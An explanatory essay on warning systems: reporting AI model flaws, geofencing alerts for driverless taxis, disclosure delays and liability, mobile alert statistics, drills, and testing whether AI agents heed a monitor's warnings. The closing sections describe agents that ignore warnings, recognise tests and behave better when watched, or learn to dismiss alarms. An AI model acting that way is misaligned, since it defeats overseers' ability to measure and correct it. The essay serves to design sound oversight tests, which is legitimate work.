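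An AI version would need the same parts: a standard report, a place to send it, and a coordinator who knows which developers and deployers to contact. It would also need legal protection for people who find hazards. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the developer's terms of use, and researchers who risk losing their accounts or being sued have good reason not to report what they find.

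The report has to be more detailed than one for ordinary software, because a model doesn't always do the same thing twice. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears in one run out of 200. A second developer that tries 100 runs has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing (0.995¹⁰⁰), and might wrongly conclude that its model is safe. It would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A report should therefore state how many runs the finder made and how many showed the behaviour, along with the exact model, its instructions and the tools it could use.

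Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A software company can often correct a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model and can't be sure that the behaviour has gone. In the meantime, the developer can add a filter or remove a tool. Deployers need an early warning too, so that they can restrict their own agents while the developer works on a fix.

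The largest developers already have a private way to warn each other. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. These arrangements are useful because a few companies make the most widely used models, and their security teams can talk frankly. But the owners of affected websites and most deployers aren't members of the forum. A coordinator outside it could pass them only the information they need, such as a list of signs to look for in their logs.

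### Warning a driverless fleet

Sometimes the hazard is in the outside world and the AI system needs the warning. A driverless taxi may head towards a fire or a gas leak because nothing on its map shows the danger. A police officer can wave down a human driver, but hand signals are an unreliable way to stop a whole fleet.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024 and operative since 1 July 2026, lets emergency officials send an "emergency geofencing message" to a company that runs autonomous vehicles. The message identifies an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

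This is a good design in several ways. The company has a list of the vehicles nearby, so the official doesn't need to know how many there are. The instruction covers both vehicles already inside the area and those on their way, whereas the messages on the night of the Key Bridge collapse were almost entirely about approaching traffic. The law also sets a time limit for the relay, which the NTSB's recommendations after the collapse did not.

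Two minutes is still long for some hazards. The dispatcher's call to the bridge's duty officer ended about 2 minutes 3 seconds before the ship struck. If the officer had sent a geofencing message immediately, a company that used its full two minutes would have redirected its vehicles about three seconds before the collision. A taxi travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so the official may need to extend the geofenced area well beyond the hazard.

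Software should be able to pass on such a message in seconds, and companies should take no more than two minutes even when something goes wrong. They should also report how many vehicles are still inside the area, since a vehicle that has been ordered to leave may not have found a way out. An official who learns that one taxi is stuck can send someone to it.

### Secrecy, liability and attackers

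A developer may delay a warning for understandable reasons, such as the fear that attackers will learn of a flaw before the owner has fixed it. That is a strong argument against announcing the flaw publicly on the first day, but a weak one against telling the owner privately.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw independently, and the owner takes three days to fix it after a warning. If the developer warns the owner at once, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the owner fixes it is 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). If the developer waits 29 days first, as OpenAI did, the chance rises to about 48% (1 − 0.98³²).

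If there is also a 5% chance that the warning itself leaks to an attacker, the figures become about 11% for the immediate warning and 50% for the late one. The developer has to send the warning eventually, so waiting doesn't avoid the risk of a leak. Waiting helps only if it makes a leak less likely or the repair faster, for example because the developer spends a day finding a secure contact.

The 2% is invented, and it may be much too high for an obscure statistics portal. But the time owners have is probably shrinking. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Burke's figure needs better support than a remark at a press conference,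 but a month's delay would be hard to defend even if the true gap were several days.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that receive the warning. If 50 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The developer can reduce the damage from a leak by sending most recipients only the protective step, such as "turn off this feature", and giving the full details to those who have to repair the flaw. Once most recipients have had time to act, a public notice can reach system owners missing from the developer's list.

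Liability is probably the harder problem. A company that reports its own agent's intrusion may be handing evidence to a prosecutor or a future plaintiff. Let R be the cost of reporting, F the penalty for hiding an incident, and d the chance that a hidden incident comes to light. A company that thinks only about money will report if:

> R < d × F

In the Medicare case, the chance of discovery, d, may have been low, since the agency hadn't noticed anything in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. If d is 10%, the penalty for silence must be more than ten times the cost of reporting to deter it. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. A large developer could easily expect to lose more than that from a bad headline.

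A government can raise F, raise d or lower R, and Australia is considering all three. The review suggested considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Bot Mutiny reported that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. He has a point about fines, but a heavier penalty for the incident itself also raises R, because reporting it then exposes the company to greater punishment. Hiding an incident must therefore carry a clearly heavier penalty than the incident itself.

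To lower R, the review suggested protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that companies give its cyber security agencies. Such protection is worthwhile if it covers only the contents of a prompt report. A company should still be responsible for the harm it reports, and a report that arrives a month late should not be protected.

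Governments also have reasons for secrecy. The Australian government has published the review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The tabled messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Some delay is fair while an agency fixes the weakness. But other website owners may have the same weakness, and a short technical notice can warn them without revealing anything embarrassing or secret.

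## Testing whether warnings arrive

A test of a warning system should count everyone in danger, including people who aren't on the sender's list. When a wildfire reached Paradise, California, in November 2018, county officials sent evacuation orders through CodeRED, a new system that residents had to sign up for. *Paradise Revisited* (Ash Center, 2026) reports that only about a third had done so, and cites a Los Angeles Times investigation that found up to 60% of the alerts to registered users failed to connect. At that failure rate, only about 13% of residents would have got an alert. A test that counted only registered users would have put the figure at 40%, and a check that the system had sent its messages would have found no problem.

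### What to measure

Suppose a bridge owner holds a drill in which 20 people have three minutes to get off the deck.

| Measure | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | People who got the warning, out of everyone on the deck | 19 of 20 |
| Time until the last person is reached | Counted from detection, not from sending | Never, since one person got no warning |
| Share who understood | People who could say what they had to do | 17 of 20 |
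| Share who acted in time | People off the deck within three minutes | 15 of 20 |
| False stops | People who stopped although the warning didn't concern them | 4 on the approach road |

If a warning reaches 19 of 20 people, the total of 20 has to come from a headcount, not from the recipient list. If the person who got no warning was a contractor missing from the list, checking against the list would give a perfect score of 19 out of 19.

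The share of people a warning reached is also a poor measure of how many acted in time. There is almost always a delay between getting an alert and taking protective action, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018).

An average delivery time can look good even when somebody is still in danger. If 19 people get the warning after 10 seconds and the last one gets it after 20 minutes, the average is about 70 seconds, well within the three minutes. If the last person never gets it, they have no delivery time to include, so the average falls to 10 seconds even though the failure is worse. The owner should therefore report the slowest time and the number of people who never got the warning.

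### Cell broadcast and the American test of 2023

In cell broadcast, a phone mast transmits a single message that every compatible phone in range picks up, much as radios pick up a station. An ordinary text message goes to one phone number at a time, but a cell broadcast doesn't require the sender to know anyone's number, and it reaches ten thousand phones as quickly as one.

The American version is called Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA). FEMA's system passes each alert to the phone companies, which broadcast it from their masts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). Many newer phones can compare their position with the target area and stay silent if they are outside it. A phone will miss the alert if it is switched off, in airplane mode or out of range of a participating company's mast, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts*.

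Phones don't confirm that they have received an alert, so phone companies' logs can't show who received one. FEMA's *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023) reported that all the participating phone companies received the alert sent in a nationwide test on 4 October 2023. To find out whether the public received it too, FEMA sponsored a survey, which RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) introduces.

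More than 80,000 people answered a survey within hours of the test. About 91% of adults with working mobile phones reported getting the alert, according to *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, an episode of the podcast The Alerting Authority. If nearly all American adults have a phone, the other 9% would be more than 20 million people.

In a second episode, The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*, RAND's researchers described which groups were less likely to report getting the alert. The more rural the area, the lower the rate, which the researchers thought was probably due to the phone network. Rates were also lower among people over 65, Verizon customers and owners of less common brands of phone. Some of the older people may have received the alert without recognising it, since they were also the least likely to have heard of the system. The rate was slightly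 lower among people with disabilities, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

The 91% figure is probably too high for a local emergency at night. The test took place on a Wednesday afternoon, and phone settings could not block it, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS) 2023 National Test FAQs* (2023). Owners can turn off most other alerts, and people with subsidised phones were almost three times as likely as others to report doing so.

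A smaller survey by an electronics industry association, CTA (2023), found that the same test reached 95% of 800 adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. CTA surveyed people online, who may be more likely than average to have a working phone switched on, so the lower figure is safer to plan with.

### Late alerts and needless ones

An earlier exercise was closer to a proper drill because the organisers knew who should get the alert. The FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023) describes local tests by 37 emergency agencies. They placed volunteers inside small target areas and asked them to complete a survey whether or not their phones showed the alert. Of 518 volunteers, 91.1% received the alert.

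The exercise also shows that a typical delivery time can be misleading. The three national phone companies typically took less than a second to put the alert on their networks. Half of the roughly 10,000 people who reported a time had the alert within two minutes of FEMA's system receiving it. But the mean was 7.6 minutes, one person in ten waited 24 minutes or more, and one in a hundred waited at least 91 minutes. Some of them had probably just not looked at their phones, but in a real emergency they would still have learned of the hazard late. These figures leave out everyone who never got the alert, and the FCC discarded reported delays of more than three hours.

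The FCC found no significant difference between urban and other areas, which seems to conflict with RAND's result. But if the 518 volunteers were split evenly between the two kinds of area, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points, so the exercise could easily have missed a real difference.

Of 56 phones that were outside the target areas and able to check their own position, 68% still displayed the alert. Because the sample was small, the FCC estimated that the true share was between 54% and 80%. In a real evacuation, alerts shown outside the target area could put thousands of unnecessary cars on the roads.

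Sending a warning through several channels reaches some people whom a single channel would miss. In a survey after Germany's national warning day in 2024, 95% of 112,822 respondents said that at least one channel had reached them, according to the disaster-prevention association DKKV. Cell broadcast reached 76%, sirens 59% and apps 56%. If those three had failed independently, they would have reached 1 − 0.24 × 0.41 × 0.44, or about 96%, close to the reported 95%. The respondents chose to take part, though, so people who never heard about the warning day are probably underrepresented.

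The channels may also fail together in a disaster. In Paradise, the fire burned phone towers, phone lines and power cables. Dutch members of parliament asked whether their country's phone alert, NL-Alert, would still work if someone sabotaged the mobile networks, and whether its steady reach of 92% was enough (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

None of these percentages measures whether people understood the warning. Durbin (2025) reported that the BBC's science reporter and some other people got a garbled message during a British test in September 2025, while the government said the alert "was broadcast correctly". Both can be true, because a message can leave the mast intact and still be unreadable on a particular phone. Bitkom's *Warnungen kommen auf dem Smartphone an* (2026) reports that 86% of smartphone users in Germany have received a cell broadcast alert, but 55% of people don't know how to behave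 in a crisis.

### A drill with faults in it

A drill should include the faults that are likely in a real emergency. For the bridge crew, the owner could:

1. Start at the hour with the fewest staff, such as 3 a.m. on a public holiday, without telling anyone who has to receive or relay the warning.
2. Send an extra worker to the site an hour beforehand, to see whether the recipient list keeps up.
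3. Switch off one channel, such as the dispatcher's usual phone line.
4. Ask one relay not to answer, and time how long the sender takes to reach the deputy.
5. Post observers to record when each person leaves the deck, and compare their count with the number who were there.

The fourth step matters even when the relays are machines. In the 2023 test, 96.6% of participating American broadcasters and other relays received the message, but the success rate for passing it on was 93.6%, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024).

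The owner should introduce the faults one at a time, to learn which cause trouble, and then combine them. Someone outside the delivery chain must know about the drill and be able to stop it if a real emergency begins. The drill should ask only for actions that are safe in themselves, such as leaving a closed bridge, and not for hard braking on a busy runway. It must stay inside the organisation, since Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill.

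### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose each trial has the same chance of failure, p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

If a warning system passes 300 trials without a failure, we can claim that it fails less than about 1% of the time. We can't claim a lower rate, because a system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts. After 30 trials without a failure, we can claim only that the rate is below about 10%. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299.

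Counting every delivery as a separate trial can overstate how thoroughly a warning system has been tested. If 20 people take part in each of 15 drills and all depend on the same mast, the drills produce 300 deliveries but only 15 trials of the mast. If the mast works in all 15, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 18% of the time.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 300 took place on weekday afternoons, they provide little evidence about a night shift with one dispatcher. To make the same claim about both, the owner needs 300 trials under each condition.

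At one drill a week, 300 drills would take nearly six years. Automatic equipment checks are much cheaper, and hourly checks would total 300 in less than two weeks. The owner can use those checks to estimate how often the equipment fails, and use the rarer full drills to look for mistakes people make.

### Drills that teach people to ignore alerts

If a crew has a drill every week and one real emergency in ten years, 520 of the 521 alarms it hears will be drills. This could produce alarm fatigue, depending largely on what the crew does during the drills. Leaving the deck each time is practice for a real emergency, but if half the crew carry on working and nobody objects, they are practising ignoring the alarm.

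The public is harder to train because nobody checks what each person does. National phone tests in 2018 and 2021 caused some confusion and resistance, according to The Conversation's *Nationwide test of wireless emergency alert system could test people's patience*. Annoyed phone owners can also turn off optional alerts.

Frequent tests should therefore disturb as few people as possible. American officials can already send a local test alert that appears only on phones whose owners have opted in. When drills ask people to act, the organiser should compare the share who do so across drills. If that share falls while the share reached stays the same, people may be learning to ignore the warning, and the organiser should hold fewer drills or enforce the response.

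### Planting a test hazard for AI agents

AI agents can go through hundreds of drills without disturbing anyone. For example, the company whose 12 sub-agents copy customer records to a new database and delete the originals could add a batch of invented records. It could then have the monitor send a warning, in the usual format, that the new database is losing records from that batch. Deleting the invented records does no harm, and the old database logs every attempt to delete them.

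The harness can save the exact text that each model receives at each step. The company can then check who got the warning without relying on anyone's memory, and compare the text with the log of attempted deletions.

| | Agent still tried to delete | Agent didn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in its context | It ignored or misread the warning, so the wording or the model needs attention | The warning probably worked |
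| Warning missing | Delivery failed | Delivery failed, but the agent had no deletion to make or stopped for another reason |

The company also needs runs with no warning. If only seven of the 12 agents try to delete the invented records in those runs, then five agents leaving the records alone in the test with a warning doesn't show that the warning reached them. The company should also count false stops, such as an agent that stops moving records from all the other batches.

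The test should cover whichever of the four delivery designs the company uses. If there is a gate, the log has to include the requests the gate refused. Otherwise, a perfect result could mean that every agent ignored the message and the gate blocked them all.

The company can test its agents with close equivalents of the faults from the bridge drill. It can start one sub-agent just after the warning goes out, compact another's context, resume a third from a saved state, and stop the orchestrator from passing anything on.

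The company should repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or orchestrator. In Chen's experiments, changing only the model that wrote the summaries greatly changed how often rules were broken afterwards. Three hundred clean runs with the old model therefore can't support the 1% claim for its replacement. If a run takes 10 minutes and the company can do ten at once, another 300 take five hours. It should count runs, not agents, because 12 agents with the same model and orchestrator are likely to fail together.

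### When an agent recognises the test

A model may detect that it is being tested, for example because every invented customer is called John Smith, and then behave more carefully than usual. Suppose an agent recognises the test in 40% of runs and always obeys the warning in those, but obeys it in only 90% of the others. The company will measure 94% obedience and conclude that the agent disobeys 6% of warnings, when it would disobey 10% of real ones. More runs of the same test would make the company more confident in the 6% figure without correcting it.

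The error can also go the other way, because an agent that decides the hazard is fake may keep deleting even though it would have stopped for a real one.

The company can reduce both errors by making the invented records realistic and planting the hazard at random times during ordinary work. The warning should come through the real channel, and the harness and staff should see the label "test" but the model should not. Staff can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. After each real warning, the company should calculate the same measures and compare them with the test results. Real warnings will be few, so the company can detect only a large difference this way.

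An agent that keeps notes between tasks may record that the monitor's last five warnings were false alarms and ignore the sixth, just as people come to ignore a weekly drill. The company should therefore remove such notes after each test. A gate at the database is easier to test, because it blocks the deletion whether or not the agent suspects a test.
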